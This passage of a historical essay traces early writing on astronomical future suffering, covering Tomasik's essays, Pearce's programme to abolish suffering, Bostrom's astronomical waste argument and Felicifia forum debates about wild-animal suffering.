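# Early essays on astronomical future suffering, 2006–2015

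## What the early writers started from

Between about 2006 and 2015, a small group of utilitarians and animal advocates argued that the future could contain far more suffering than all of history. Settlers might bring wildlife to other planets, and people with enough computing power might run simulations detailed enough that the beings inside them have experiences. Either would multiply the number of beings able to suffer. The group published mostly on personal websites and discussion forums. Its most prolific member, Brian Tomasik, put his first essays online in 2006, at about nineteen, on a site he later renamed Essays on Reducing Suffering. David Pearce, a philosopher who already had a programme for abolishing suffering through biotechnology, reserved the web address for him.

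Readers today usually know these concerns as "s-risks", short for suffering risks, a term that dates from 2016 and 2017, after the essays. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) distinguishes suffering risks from existential risks, which are risks of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. On its definition, an event that adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future with 10³⁵ happy ones is a suffering risk but not an existential risk. The early essays did not make this distinction. In December 2012, Tomasik described his own aim as a way of reducing existential risk, since a future full of misery would also curtail the good that could come from Earth. In a footnote, the Center credits him with having "essentially coined the term". That seems fair, since he had the idea and used similar wording in the title of *Risks of Astronomical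 Future Suffering* (2011), but other people later defined the term.

### Texts that kept changing

The essays are hard to date because Tomasik kept editing them. In his history of Essays on Reducing Suffering, he writes that he constantly edits his pages, often leaves the revisions incomplete, and does not necessarily agree with everything he wrote a few years earlier.

Tomasik says he first wrote his essay on astronomical future suffering in December 2011, made major updates in December 2012, March 2013 and October 2013, and last changed it in July 2019. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites it as a 2013 work. The December 2011 version was a sketch of a few bad scenarios with no overall estimate. In March 2013 Tomasik added a probability of about 75 percent that colonizing space would cause more suffering than it reduces. The current copy gives about 70 percent, a figure that dates from years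 after 2011. It also credits Caspar Oesterheld with an argument about competition from extraterrestrials that is not in the earlier text.

A second essay, Tomasik's (2013) classification of the types of negative utilitarianism, changed more substantially. Tomasik first published it as a forum post and rewrote it after a reader found what he calls a major flaw, so the argument in the August 2016 copy differs somewhat from the March 2013 version. A newer copy, *Three types of negative utilitarianism*, changes some of the terms again and adds a section on the "continuum fallacy".

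The best evidence of what someone thought in a given year is a text that nobody has revised since, such as a dated forum post, an archived copy or an early translation. One such text is *Worlds of Suffering*, The Hoover Hog's interview of 29 October 2008 with "Alan Dawrst". Tomasik first published his site under that pseudonym, according to the article *Brian Tomasik* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Where only a revised copy of a text survives, its claims are safe evidence only of what the writer thought when it was last updated.

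Tomasik recalls that before 2006 he was "a very ordinary utilitarian" who thought it a moral priority to create new happiness, and that he changed his mind in 2006 as he thought about torture and read Pearce. The interview doesn't confirm the year, but it shows that he had changed his mind by October 2008. By then he was comparing the business rule of maximizing expected profit with his own rule of maximizing the expected reduction in suffering.

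### How much happiness makes up for suffering

His change of mind was a move between neighbouring ethical views. Classical utilitarians want to maximize total happiness minus total suffering. Negative utilitarians hold that reducing suffering is the only aim, or that it always comes before creating happiness. Negative-leaning utilitarians give happiness some weight, but think a great deal of it is needed to outweigh extreme suffering. A person's exchange rate is the amount of happiness they think is needed to make up for a given amount of suffering.

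Whether a life or a world counts as good can depend on how much happiness is thought to make up for a given amount of suffering. Suppose a life contains fifty contented years and one hour of agony in a fire. Ann and Ben agree on every fact about this life, but Ann thinks ten contented years make up for the hour, while Ben thinks it takes a thousand. Measured in contented years, the life's value is 50 − 10 = 40 for Ann and 50 − 1,000 = −950 for Ben. Now suppose a world of such lives in which only one person in ten goes through the hour. That world has 500 contented years for each hour of agony, which comes to +490 for Ann and −500 for Ben. Ben can agree that nine in ten lives there are good and still judge the world worse than an empty one.

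A person will generally judge a world good if its ratio of happiness to suffering exceeds their exchange rate, which is how much happiness they think it takes to outweigh one unit of suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk applies the same test to human extinction, saying that preventing it is good by a person's own values only if the expected ratio of future happiness to suffering is above that person's exchange rate. Two people can therefore disagree about the future because they predict different ratios, or because they predict the same ratio but have different exchange rates. Much of the later argument doesn't distinguish between these two disagreements.

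Tomasik's own exchange rate was extreme, and he was unsure whether he had one at all. In the essay on negative utilitarianism Tomasik lays out three beliefs that all attract him:

- Enough happiness can outweigh a small pain, such as mild nausea on a day with a good friend.
- No pain is infinitely worse than any other pain.
- No amount of time in heaven could make up for a day in hell.

It cannot all be true that happiness can outweigh a small pain such as nausea, that hell is only finitely worse than nausea, and that no amount of happiness can outweigh hell. If the first two beliefs are true, enough happiness can outweigh hell. Someone who rejects the first belief is a negative utilitarian in the strict sense, and someone who rejects the third is negative-leaning. Someone who rejects the second holds that happiness can make up for pains below some threshold of intensity but never for pains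 above it.

Tomasik did not choose between strict negative and negative-leaning utilitarianism, and he thought the choice hardly mattered in practice. Even as a negative-leaning utilitarian, he would need more than 1,000,000 times as much happiness as suffering to consider the future good. He expected a ratio between 1:1 and 10:1 in humanity's future, and certainly no higher than 1,000:1, so the future would be bad on either view. This conclusion depends heavily on the predicted ratio. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that some notable effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, privately estimated it at 1,000,000:1, which the Center considered far too high. If that estimate were right, a negative-leaning utilitarian with Tomasik's threshold would consider the future close to break-even, while a strict negative utilitarian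 would still consider it bad.

Academic philosophers gave these views little support, and one of them, Toby Ord, knew of no mainstream philosopher who had ever defended negative utilitarianism. His *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* traces the idea to remarks by Karl Popper, who meant reducing suffering as a rule of thumb for public policy. R. N. Smart named the position and raised the standard objection to it, that a consistent negative utilitarian would support destroying the world, even violently, because the suffering involved would be small compared with that of everyday life.

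He objects that the milder, negative-leaning form, on which suffering counts more than happiness, needs a common unit for the two, and he sees only two candidates. If the unit is moral importance, a unit of suffering matters exactly as much as a unit of happiness by definition, and the view becomes classical utilitarianism. If the unit is what an experience contributes to a person's own wellbeing, the view rules out trades that are good for everyone involved. Suppose each person would accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, that trade scores 10 − 50 = −40, and a negative-leaning utilitarian has to stop it.

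In his essay, Tomasik denies that there is any objective fact about how much happiness or suffering an experience holds. He states his million-to-one exchange rate in the amounts of happiness and suffering that a median classical utilitarian would assign, so the rate measures how much worse he considers torture to be than most people do. This makes the figure intelligible but weakens the idea that negative-leaning utilitarianism is a separate theory, since a negative-leaning utilitarian of this kind looks much like a classical one who assigns a very large negative number to extreme pain. It also leaves open whose number should count when a person would willingly accept the pain.

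### The astronomical waste argument

The early writers took their sense of scale from "Astronomical Waste," a short paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in the journal *Utilitas* in 2003. Every second, stars give off energy that an advanced civilization could have used to support lives, and Bostrom estimated how many potential lives are lost while we delay settling the stars. He made one estimate for minds running on computers and a more cautious one for biological humans.

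| | Simulated minds | Biological humans |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the Virgo Supercluster | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| Computing power per star | 10⁴² operations per second | not needed |
| Computing power per human brain | 10¹⁷ operations per second | not needed |
| People per star | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| People in the supercluster at one time | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Potential lives lost per second of delay | about 10²⁹ | over 10¹³ |

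The Virgo Supercluster is the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. The last row follows from the one above it if a life lasts roughly a century, since a century has about three billion seconds and 10³⁸ divided by three billion is close to 10²⁹. Bostrom also mentions a published estimate of 10⁴⁶ lives per century, based on the growth of entropy, but prefers not to rely on it because no known technology could use all that entropy. He says the exact numbers matter less than the fact that they are huge. They count how many people could exist. Toby Newberry points out about earlier estimates, in *How many lives does the future hold*, that this is different from how many will exist in expectation.

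Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian should care far more about whether humanity ever colonizes space than about speeding up technology, even though a single second gained is worth more lives than have ever been lived. Let *L* be the number of years for which the stars stay usable, *p* the probability that colonization ever happens, and *T* the delay before it begins. The expected number of lives is then roughly proportional to *p* × (*L* − *T*). Raising *p* by one percentage point makes up for any delay of up to a hundredth of *L*. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a hundredth of *L* is at least ten million years, which agrees with Bostrom's figure. The delays that anyone can cause or prevent amount only to years or decades, so Bostrom shortens the utilitarian's instruction to "Minimize existential risk!" Later authors often use "astronomical waste" for the loss from extinction, as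 the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry notes, but in Bostrom's paper the phrase refers to the loss from delay.

The argument works only for people who count the loss of possible lives as a loss. Bostrom considers a "person-affecting" utilitarian, whose duties are mainly to people who exist now or will exist in any case. For this person, sudden extinction is bad chiefly because it would take about forty years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, a disaster comparable to world poverty or disease. If people alive today have some chance of living long enough to enjoy a settled galaxy, speed becomes important again, because they would die first if progress were slow.

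Tomasik accepted the calculation despite such objections. He assumed a total utilitarianism in which the badness of suffering grows in proportion to the number of bad experiences, so beings who do not yet exist count in full. He also accepted multiplying small probabilities by enormous stakes. In The Hoover Hog interview he observed that few people keep maximizing expected value once the probabilities become very small and the stakes very large. He had done so himself, to the point of adopting Christianity because of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal punishment outweighs any finite sacrifice. Readers who balk at that step have some reason to be wary of Bostrom's sums too, in which a slight change in the odds outweighs nearly everything else because it is multiplied by such a large number.

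The essays went on to question Bostrom's premise that the lives in his table would be worth living, which he calls "a weak assumption". He gives two reasons for it. People commonly suppose that even present human lives are typically worthwhile, and a civilization able to colonize the supercluster could probably provide at least the minimum conditions for a good life.

Both reasons leave room for doubt. Whether a typical life is worthwhile depends on an exchange rate, as the example of Ann and Ben shows, and the paper does not specify one. A civilization that could provide good conditions may not choose to, or may lose control of its future to something that has no interest in providing them. The table also counts only humans and human-like minds, while the same planets and computers could support animals, or simulated creatures far simpler and far more numerous than people. Bostrom's figures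 have to be multiplied by the value of an average life. If that value is negative, each second of delay in colonization prevents 10²⁹ lives that would be bad on average.

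## David Pearce's programme to abolish suffering, 1995–2009

Bostrom assumed that a civilization able to settle the stars could also give its members decent lives. Eight years before his paper, Pearce (1995) proposed in *The Hedonistic Imperative* to ensure this by changing the biology of humans, and then of all other animals, so that they could not suffer. If nobody suffers, exchange rates no longer matter. Ann and Ben would both approve of a world with a trillion contented lives and no agony, and a strict negative utilitarian would not object to it.

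Pearce calls this the abolitionist project. He later credited Lewis Mancini with an earlier blueprint, published in *Medical Hypotheses* in 1990, which he found long after writing his own.

A note at the front of the current manifesto says that everything except the replies to objections dates from 1995, but the text has changed slightly since then. The abstract in one copy names genetic engineering and nanotechnology as the means of ending suffering, while the web version, HedWeb's *Paradise-Engineering and the Post-Darwinian Transition*, mentions only genetic engineering. Pearce's shorter statement of the programme, *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), began as talks at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at a charity conference on happiness. It has changed too. A blog post from November 2007, *Going toward freedom from pain and suffering*, preserves an opening in which Pearce says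 "I predict we will abolish suffering", words that are not in the current introduction.

### Moving the set-point

According to Pearce, pain, fear and low mood exist because they helped animals survive and breed. Lasting contentment would have made an animal less driven, so the brain has feedback mechanisms that pull mood back towards a personal average after good or bad news. This pull is known as the hedonic treadmill, and the average as the hedonic set-point.

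Twin studies suggest that people partly inherit their set-points. Pearce concludes in *The Abolitionist Project* that no political or economic reform can end suffering. He expects that even with unlimited wealth and eternal youth, people would on average feel little better than hunter-gatherers did. He admits that this is hard to prove without better brain scanning, and relies on suicide rates instead. Suicide rates are weak evidence for such a large claim, and he also says that prolonged stress can lower a person's set-point, which means that circumstances have some effect. But his programme depends only on the weaker claim that biology limits how well people can feel and that technology could raise the limit.

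Pearce considers electrodes, drugs and genes as ways to raise well-being. Wireheading means stimulating the brain's pleasure centres through implanted electrodes. Rats that can do this by pressing a lever keep at it for days, neglecting food and sleep, and the pleasure doesn't fade with use. Pearce grants that wireheading would banish pain, but he rejects it as a general solution. Wireheads don't want to raise children, so natural selection would favour people who declined the electrodes. People in uniform bliss would also stop responding to what happens around them.

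Pearce's model for a better drug was iproniazid. In the early 1950s, patients at an American tuberculosis sanatorium took it for their illness and became unusually cheerful after a few weeks, and they didn't need ever larger doses to stay that way. The drug blocks an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, serotonin and related chemicals in the brain. Pearce wanted safer successors that would also act slowly, because people are less likely to binge on a drug if the reward comes days later. He still regarded drugs as a stop-gap, since abolishing suffering with them would mean medicating every child from birth for life.

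Genetic engineering could make the change once and let children inherit it. Pearce's best evidence that it might work is a small group of people whom psychiatrists call hyperthymic. They are almost always very happy, without being manic, and they respond sensibly to events. If genes explain part of their temperament, parents could choose those genes for their children, and engineers could later add extra copies. People would still adapt to good and bad events, but their mood would return to a much higher set-point. Hyperthymic people show that high spirits and good judgement can go together, but not that anyone can do without pain, since they presumably still feel it when they touch a hot stove.

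Pearce's answer is a mind guided by "gradients of bliss". He argues that to act well, an animal needs to notice that one state is worse than another, which depends only on the difference between them. If a person's feelings range from −10 (agony) to +10 (delight), a hand on a hot stove might feel like −9. If 80 were added to every feeling, the range would run from +70 to +90 and the burn would feel like +71, but pulling the hand away would bring as much improvement as before. Someone who preferred Mozart to Beethoven would still do so. To the objection that +71 might feel like misery to a person used to +90, Pearce replies that the lesser of two delights isn't painful, just as the lesser of two pains isn't pleasant.

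The arithmetic shows that a person who felt only degrees of bliss could still rank their options, but not that a dip in bliss would make them pull a hand off a stove as fast as agony does. Pearce's fallback is to have prostheses and robots do unpleasant jobs such as detecting damage. He thinks they could react to harm without feeling anything.

He also often compares his programme to anaesthesia, which would have seemed absurd two hundred years ago. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* adds that in 1847 a New York medical journal published the opinion that pain was vital to surgery. Doctors have evidently been wrong about the need for pain before. But an anaesthetist stops pain for a few hours while other people look after the patient, whereas Pearce wants people to live without it.

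In the manifesto Pearce calls himself a negative utilitarian, though he aimed the 2007 talk at a wider audience. For classical utilitarians, he says, the project is "Bentham plus biotechnology". His programme also gives negative utilitarians a goal other than an empty world. He refuses to consider what he calls a "holocaust option", ending biological suffering by destroying people's bodies and uploading their minds to computers.

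Pearce expected parents to eliminate much of human suffering through the genes they chose for their children. He argued that once parents can make this choice, most will choose a cheerful temperament, and genes for misery will become rarer over the generations. He concedes that this argument is neither rigorous nor decisive. It also applies only to humans, although he forecast an end to suffering in everything that can feel. In the manifesto he predicted that the last unpleasant experience on Earth would happen before the year 4000, at a moment that could be dated precisely, and would perhaps be a minor pain in some obscure sea creature.

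### Among the transhumanists

Pearce's plan suited the transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. His 2011 overview for Manniska Plus Magazine traces the modern movement to Max More, Natasha Vita-More and their colleagues at the Extropy Institute. According to the EA Forum, Pearce and Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association, which later became Humanity+, in 1998. Pearce, who turned Tomasik's attention to suffering, was therefore a colleague of Bostrom's five years before Bostrom published his paper on astronomical waste.

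The Transhumanist Declaration also dates from 1998. In *The Fate of the Meat World*, a set of slides from 2010, Pearce quotes it as advocating "the well-being of all sentience", including animals and any future artificial minds. He quotes a version updated in 2009, so the original wording may have been different. Not everyone in the movement put suffering first. In February 2010 Pearce called transhumanism "an exceedingly broad church", with interests ranging from life extension to artificial intelligence.

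Some transhumanists may already have discussed futures worse than extinction in the late 1990s. A participant in Extropians, an early transhumanist mailing list, recalled almost twenty years later that members had worried about worlds they wouldn't want to live in, as well as about being wiped out. The participant called the memory somewhat fuzzy, thought many of the worries were really about future people losing today's values, and remembered the group as mostly optimistic. The recollection is not evidence that anyone had worked out an argument about astronomical suffering.

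### Reprogramming predators

Pearce included animals from the start because he thought most of the world's suffering happens to them. He expected meat grown from cells to replace animal farming, since people who could buy tastier meat without killing anything would find the moral arguments easier to accept. But wild animals would still starve, die of thirst and be eaten alive. In 1995 he proposed long-acting contraceptives for grazing animals and an end to breeding big cats.

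*Reprogramming Predators* (2009) describes how people could end predation. Wildlife managers could put carnivores on contraceptives and let them die out, then limit the numbers of zebra and buffalo in the same way. Pearce cites the use of contraception on elephants in the Kruger National Park as a precedent. Alternatively, they could keep the lions but change their behaviour and feed them cultured meat. Experimenters can already steer a rat by rewarding it through electrodes in its brain, and Pearce imagines fitting predators with similar devices, along with cameras and satellite tracking. He also mentions Kamunyak, a Kenyan lioness who adopted baby oryx at least six times between 2002 and 2004, as a hint of what genetic changes might achieve.

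Pearce answers readers who think the plan unnatural by saying that people who already lived in a world without cruelty would never dream of bringing it back. That is a fair challenge to anyone who defends predation only because it exists, but it doesn't show that the plan would work, and Pearce calls the project "more of a sketch than a blueprint". His examples also concern a few large animals. He estimates that there are about 30,000 lions and about 10¹⁹ insects, but leaves insects for later because he thinks they are less sentient.

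The current copy of the essay, last updated in 2015, describes CRISPR genome editing as "a game-changer". Pearce can't have written that in 2009, because the technique didn't exist yet. The opening has changed less, and matches the reprint in *The Problem of Predation* (Pearce 2012).

Pearce relies on what he calls the Principle of Weak Benevolence to argue that people would pay for all this. He says most shoppers will buy free-range eggs if battery eggs are only a penny cheaper, but sales of free-range eggs fall sharply if the difference is 20 pence. He infers that people are at least slightly kind, and would choose to end suffering in nature if technology made the sacrifice trivial, which he admits is "a big if".

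### Cosmic rescue missions

If suffering is bad wherever it happens, the duty to end it may extend beyond Earth. Pearce discusses this in one of the manifesto's *Objections*, a reply to a challenge from Tom Murcko. The reply is undated, but it mentions the supernova evidence that the universe's expansion is accelerating. Astronomers announced that evidence in 1998, so Pearce wrote at least part of the reply after that.

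Murcko argued that if there are millions of intelligent species, many are probably more advanced than humans. Some may already be abolishing suffering, in which case they hardly need human help. Others will have different goals, and the most advanced species will get its way whatever humans do.

Pearce answers that nobody has found any sign of other civilizations, so the job is probably ours. Self-copying robotic probes could spread through the galaxy's 400 billion stars in millions or tens of millions of years. Wherever they found suffering animals, they could redesign the ecosystems and rewrite the genomes, as he proposed to do on Earth. He thinks the same methods might work there because life probably has to start from carbon and liquid water, and because pleasure and pain are an efficient way to steer any animal that moves. He admits that this is "a lot of ifs" and that nobody has evidence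 for or against alien animals. Even so, he sees a presumption in favour of helping them, just as he thinks a passer-by should save a drowning toddler without knowing whether one of the child's grandchildren will be a Hitler.

Unlike the toddler, whom the passer-by can see, suffering animals on other planets may not exist. If they do, and only a spacefaring civilization could reach them, then people who want to reduce suffering have a reason to support space colonization and to prevent human extinction.

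Tomasik, who credits Pearce with the phrase "cosmic rescue missions", rejects this conclusion in his essay on astronomical future suffering. His objections appear in the 2019 copy and may have been added after the 2011 original. He points out that nobody has found any extraterrestrials, and that most that exist may be more like bacteria or plants than animals. He adds that people might not support a rescue, because environmentalists would want to leave alien habitats alone and others wouldn't want to spend the energy unless they planned to mine the planets.

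Tomasik thinks that humans could more easily spread suffering, by making other planets habitable or sending microbes to them, than relieve it. There may be many more planets that could support life than planets that already have it, and we know that some Earth life can suffer. A capsule of microbes is also simpler to send than a probe that can re-engineer an ecosystem. Rescuers would have to find the sufferers, understand their biology and look after them indefinitely, while someone seeding a planet would only have to deliver the capsule. People may not choose the easier task, though, and Tomasik allows that there may be little support for spreading life.

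He also argues that colonization would probably increase suffering even if every reachable planet had suffering animals and humanity were determined to save them. Life on a planet uses only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilization that captured more of that energy could run vastly more computation, and total suffering would rise unless very little of that computation involved suffering.

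This argument depends on whether computers can suffer, and Pearce doubts that they can. In 2007 he said he was sceptical that conventional computers would ever be conscious in any interesting way. In *Darwinian Hellworlds and Cosmic Rescue Missions* (Pearce, 2025), he called them "zombies" because he thinks they can't bind separate pieces of information into a single experience. The editor of Pearce's collected essays calls the conjecture behind this view highly speculative and reports that Pearce agrees.

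On Bostrom's figures, ruling out digital minds makes the possible population 10¹⁵ times smaller. Tomasik replies that even a sceptic should give digital consciousness some probability. If Bostrom's figures are right, a probability of one in a million would still imply an expected billion simulated people for every biological one.

### Why Tomasik chose other priorities

Tomasik (2016), in *Why I Don't Focus on the Hedonistic Imperative*, applied similar reasoning to Pearce's programme on Earth. He thinks it more than 50 percent likely that machines will replace most biological life within a few centuries. If animals are still common then, either civilization has collapsed and lacks the resources for the programme, or it has advanced and can carry it out with far fewer resources than people would need today. He sees little reason to start now in either case. This conclusion is too hasty, because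 the programme may take fewer resources later only if somebody has done the early research.

Pearce had objected to wireheading because natural selection would work against it. Tomasik applies the same objection to gradients of bliss. Evolution gave animals pain as well as pleasure, and if pain confers any advantage, people who keep it may outcompete those who give it up. Only a singleton, a single agent or government strong enough to control the future, could reliably stop such competition. Tomasik therefore thinks that influencing who holds power in the future, and what they value, is more important than developing better mood technologies.

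Tomasik is also less hopeful than Pearce about human kindness. In 2016 governments still hadn't outlawed factory farming. People were even debating whether to use gene drives against mosquitoes (engineered genes that spread through a wild population), though he thought this could save over a million human lives a year. Tomasik would rather encourage things people already do for their own benefit that happen to reduce the number of wild animals, such as building on their habitats. He guesses that humans may already have cut the total suffering on Earth by about 10 percent in this way, but he puts a question mark after the figure. Both men think most people will sacrifice little for animals, but they disagree about whether helping wild animals will ever become cheap enough for that not to matter.

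Pearce's 2025 slides deal with some of the difficulties Tomasik raised, though not as a direct reply to him. Pearce asks whether Earth might be the only planet with life, and leaves the question open. He now considers human space travel unrealistic and would send AI instead. He acknowledges that this creates a new problem, because machines that feel nothing would have to work out which aliens can feel. He expects "immense opposition" to redesigning nature, and answers that humans already interfere with it on a massive scale, so they may as well do it kindly. None of this answers Tomasik's worry that a civilization able to launch rescue missions would create more suffering elsewhere.

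Other suffering reducers have also chosen not to prioritize the biotechnology. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) includes a piece subtitled "Reasons not to prioritize the Abolitionist Project". Tomasik kept Pearce's concern for wild animals and for suffering beyond Earth, but not his confidence that suffering would end. He thinks Pearce's greatest influence has been persuading people, including Tomasik himself, to care about reducing suffering.

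## Utilitarian websites and forums, 2006–2012

Pearce's *The Hedonistic Imperative* influenced Tomasik, who first wrote to Pearce in June 2006 with questions about the book. Pearce replied, "how can I encourage you to get a website?" and soon reserved the address utilitarian-essays.com, where Tomasik could publish.

Tomasik traces the essays on his website, Essays on Reducing Suffering, to a high-school English class in 2003 whose teacher assigned 500 words a week on a philosophical topic. He kept writing after the class ended, sent a long collection to a few friends in the summer of 2005, and learned HTML in 2006 to turn it into web pages.

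The June 2006 version of the collection is still online as a record of what he believed at nineteen. He says he was then a utilitarian along the lines of Peter Singer, the philosopher known for his arguments about poverty and animals. He credits his change of mind that year to Pearce's writing and to an unnamed friend who felt that happiness could not outweigh extreme suffering. He says his essays came to reflect his new view only gradually. An essay from 2006 or 2007 may therefore argue from either position, even in an unrevised copy.

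In 2008, on another friend's advice, he changed the site's title from "A Collection of Essays on Utilitarianism" to "Essays on Reducing Suffering". He no longer endorsed conventional utilitarianism, and he had noticed that the word put people off, whereas almost everyone favours reducing suffering.

The site had few readers. By 2013 it received about 145 unique page views a day, and Tomasik thinks his own visits may have inflated the figure by 5 to 10 percent. He wrote in his spare time for much of this period. According to his EA Forum biography, he studied computer science, mathematics and statistics at Swarthmore College and worked as a software engineer at Microsoft from 2009 to 2013. The biography also says that one of his 2006 essays made the first explicit case for "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate more.

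### Two forums called Felicifia

Most of the surviving discussion took place on Felicifia, a forum for utilitarians. Its name alludes to the "felicific calculus", Jeremy Bentham's proposed method of adding up pleasures and pains. Seth Baum began it as a personal blog in September 2006 and turned it into a group site that December.

Accounts of what happened next differ. The EA Forum's *Felicifia* entry dates the group site to late 2006 or early 2007, and says that Ryan Carey and Sasha Cooper created a new forum in 2008 and that people abandoned the old one shortly afterwards. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Felicifia a utilitarianism forum*, who had obtained the old site's files from Baum, wrote that the original "went extinct around 2007". An AI-generated abstract of Tomasik's *History of Old Felicifia* (2018) describes a single forum that moved to new software in 2008 and closed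 in 2010, after spammers took it over.

The site that closed in 2010 must have been the old one, because members of the new one were still posting in July 2014. The old site probably lost its writers in 2007 or 2008 and stayed online until 2010 with only spammers posting. Members' profiles on the new forum support the 2008 date. Carey joined on 5 October 2008 and Tomasik on 28 October, the day before The Hoover Hog published its interview with him.

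Baum and James Evans, who also helped Tomasik with his website, put the old site back online in 2012. It soon failed again, and Tomasik built a simpler archive in 2018. The newer forum eventually became inaccessible too, and survives as a volunteer's copy. The copy shows the name each member used last, so posts from 2010 appear under "Brian Tomasik", although the people replying wrote "Hi Alan" because they knew him as Alan Dawrst.

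The EA Forum lists Toby Ord and Carl Shulman as contributors to Felicifia alongside Tomasik, and earning to give, wild animals and the timing of donations among its subjects. A user called spindoctor, who joined in December 2009, started threads on the Gates Foundation, fox hunting, vegan bakeries and whether utilitarians should date omnivores. Another thread was about the question "Why is the utilitarian movement so small?"

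### A lobby group for wild animals

In *Lobby group for wild animal suffering?* (March 2010), spindoctor proposed an organization to make people care about animals suffering in nature. A couple of pages by Alan Dawrst had been enough to convince spindoctor. Spindoctor guessed that fewer than a hundred people, perhaps fewer than fifty, held this view, and wanted a thousand people actively spreading it.

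As evidence that the public might be sympathetic, spindoctor described three scenes from television and the news. A BBC cameraman was distressed at having to film Komodo dragons waiting for days while a wounded cow weakened. Another broke the BBC's rule against intervening and freed a penguin from a hole in the snow. A burned koala became famous around the world after a firefighter gave it water during the Australian bushfires of 2009.

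Arepo, who posted almost as often on the forum as Tomasik (1,065 posts to 1,130), pointed out that all the examples were animals people find easy to like, whereas few people mind what happens to spiders. Removing predators could cause population booms, then famine and disease. The right policy would also depend on whether wild animals' lives are good or bad on balance. If they are bad, as Arepo expected, the most realistic remedy might be to wipe out most non-human life once people could manage without it, an idea Arepo found "very emotionally unpalatable". If they are good, a total utilitarian might want to seed the universe with more of them.

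Gee Joe, a vegan member, thought the campaign was premature because people who hadn't yet accepted duties to farm animals would dismiss anyone who talked about wild ones. Gee Joe said the cameraman who pitied the cow probably ate beef every week, and thought critics had already used Singer's strangest opinions to dismiss his arguments about poverty and factory farming.

In reply, spindoctor argued that moral progress isn't automatic. Future people might come to protect the animals in their care and still believe that nature should stay "pristine and apart". If so, somebody had to make the case for helping wild animals early, even though nobody could yet do much for them. Arepo thought the idea was unlikely to die out, because it followed from utilitarianism and would last as long as utilitarianism did. About two hours later, spindoctor deferred to Arepo, as a relative newcomer who didn't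 know how widely people held such views.

Tomasik joined the thread seven weeks later and took spindoctor's original side. He wrote that people on a forum like this one easily forget how varied human concerns are, and that most people think it wrong to interfere with nature. He later posted comments from animal activists' forums to support this. One activist wrote, "Animals in nature are doing just fine." Another, called Pilgrim, found Alan Dawrst's argument "sensible and true", but held that people have a duty not to cause suffering and no duty to prevent suffering that others cause. Tomasik chose the comments himself, so they don't show how common these views were, but they do show that someone could care about animals, follow the argument and still reject the conclusion. Arepo's reply had not allowed for this.

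Jesper Östman had noticed something similar among the utilitarians he knew. Those who thought meat-eating might be justified immediately accepted that wild animals were important, while some of the vegans resisted the idea. He suspected that people who campaigned against factory farming had emotional or strategic reasons to ignore the subject. His observations were limited to acquaintances, but they suggested that animal advocates might not be the easiest people to recruit.

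The thread resumed in December 2012. Hedonic Treader, another regular, argued that if a powerful AI built the future, most of the suffering would probably occur inside computer programs that didn't resemble wild animals. Tomasik replied that he expected to work on both problems, starting with wild animals because that cause was more concrete and already had some momentum.

Peter Hurford, the forum's head administrator, preferred advertisements for vegetarianism because they give people something to do, and he thought people who change their behaviour often change their beliefs too. Tomasik answered that the civil rights and gay rights movements had changed culture largely by raising awareness. But those movements could also demand particular laws, as he partly acknowledged when he mentioned school desegregation, while campaigners for wild animals had no comparable demand to make.

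When Hedonic Treader asked how much money such a charity could use, Tomasik guessed that the first $25,000 a year, enough for one employee, would do the most good per dollar. He still expected modest returns at $15 million a year and 500 staff. In April 2014 Daniel Dorado announced Animal Ethics, a new organization whose subjects included wild-animal suffering. "Yes, it finally happened," Tomasik wrote, four years after spindoctor's first post.

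### The pamphlet and the insects

In *Pamphlet on wild-animal suffering*, posted two months after spindoctor's proposal, Tomasik (2010) shared a draft that he thought of handing out at his local shopping mall. He had left out a favourite quotation from Richard Dawkins in case it offended religious readers. The first detailed criticism of the draft arrived about an hour after he posted it, and within ten hours he had rewritten the main paragraph.

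The argument was mostly about insects. Jason Kilwala advised mentioning them less, since concern for them might be too big a leap for readers. He recalled that Tomasik's own sister had called her brother crazy for worrying about insects. Tomasik was reluctant. He wrote that he didn't really care that much about the issue if people didn't come to care about insects and other small, numerous animals, and he didn't want readers to think he was campaigning about flipper bands on penguins.

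Kilwala replied that Tomasik was confusing his goal with one way of reaching it. He said the goal concerned how people would treat sentient beings in the long run, and that it might not be necessary to persuade them to care about insects now. He guessed that about 0.01 percent of people in rich countries took insect welfare seriously. Tomasik thought the number was higher and pointed to the many web pages where ordinary people debate whether insects feel pain. Östman answered that wondering whether an animal feels pain is very different from being willing to spend money on it. He had met several people who thought that spending resources on insects was madness, or proof that utilitarianism must be wrong. He suggested starting with larger animals and extending people's concern in stages.

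None of them had tested either approach on the public. When Tomasik asked whether one passage made his position clear, Kilwala said this was "an empirical question". Östman offered to try the pamphlet on people in his university department, but the thread contains no report of how they reacted.

Pablo Stafforini, a frequent contributor then in Oxford, noticed that the draft pamphlet gave facts about wild animals without saying why they mattered, so he proposed opening with "Suffering is horrible--it should not exist." Tomasik accepted this. He also adopted Stafforini's suggestion to list research questions, such as where in the animal kingdom sentience begins, and added that the answers could guide decisions about preserving habitats or spreading life into space.

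The draft had advised against "policing nature", but Pearce argued that people should do so, starting with the animals that are easiest to help. He gave the example of elephants, which slowly starve when their sixth and last set of molars wears down, and are often eaten alive after they collapse. He proposed dentures for them, along with contraception to keep herds from outgrowing their food supply. He put the cost of a full welfare package for Africa's roughly 500,000 elephants at perhaps $2 billion a year, or about $4,000 per elephant, but admitted that this was a rough estimate. He said ecologists and population biologists, rather than philosophers, should do the detailed modelling.

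Tomasik disagreed. He estimated that even if concern should be proportional to brain size, all those elephants would count for about 2.5 million humans. Stafforini agreed that small animals probably suffer far more in total. He said that the best opportunities for a utilitarian are important because of the number of beings involved rather than how intensely each one suffers.

### Pinpricks and agony

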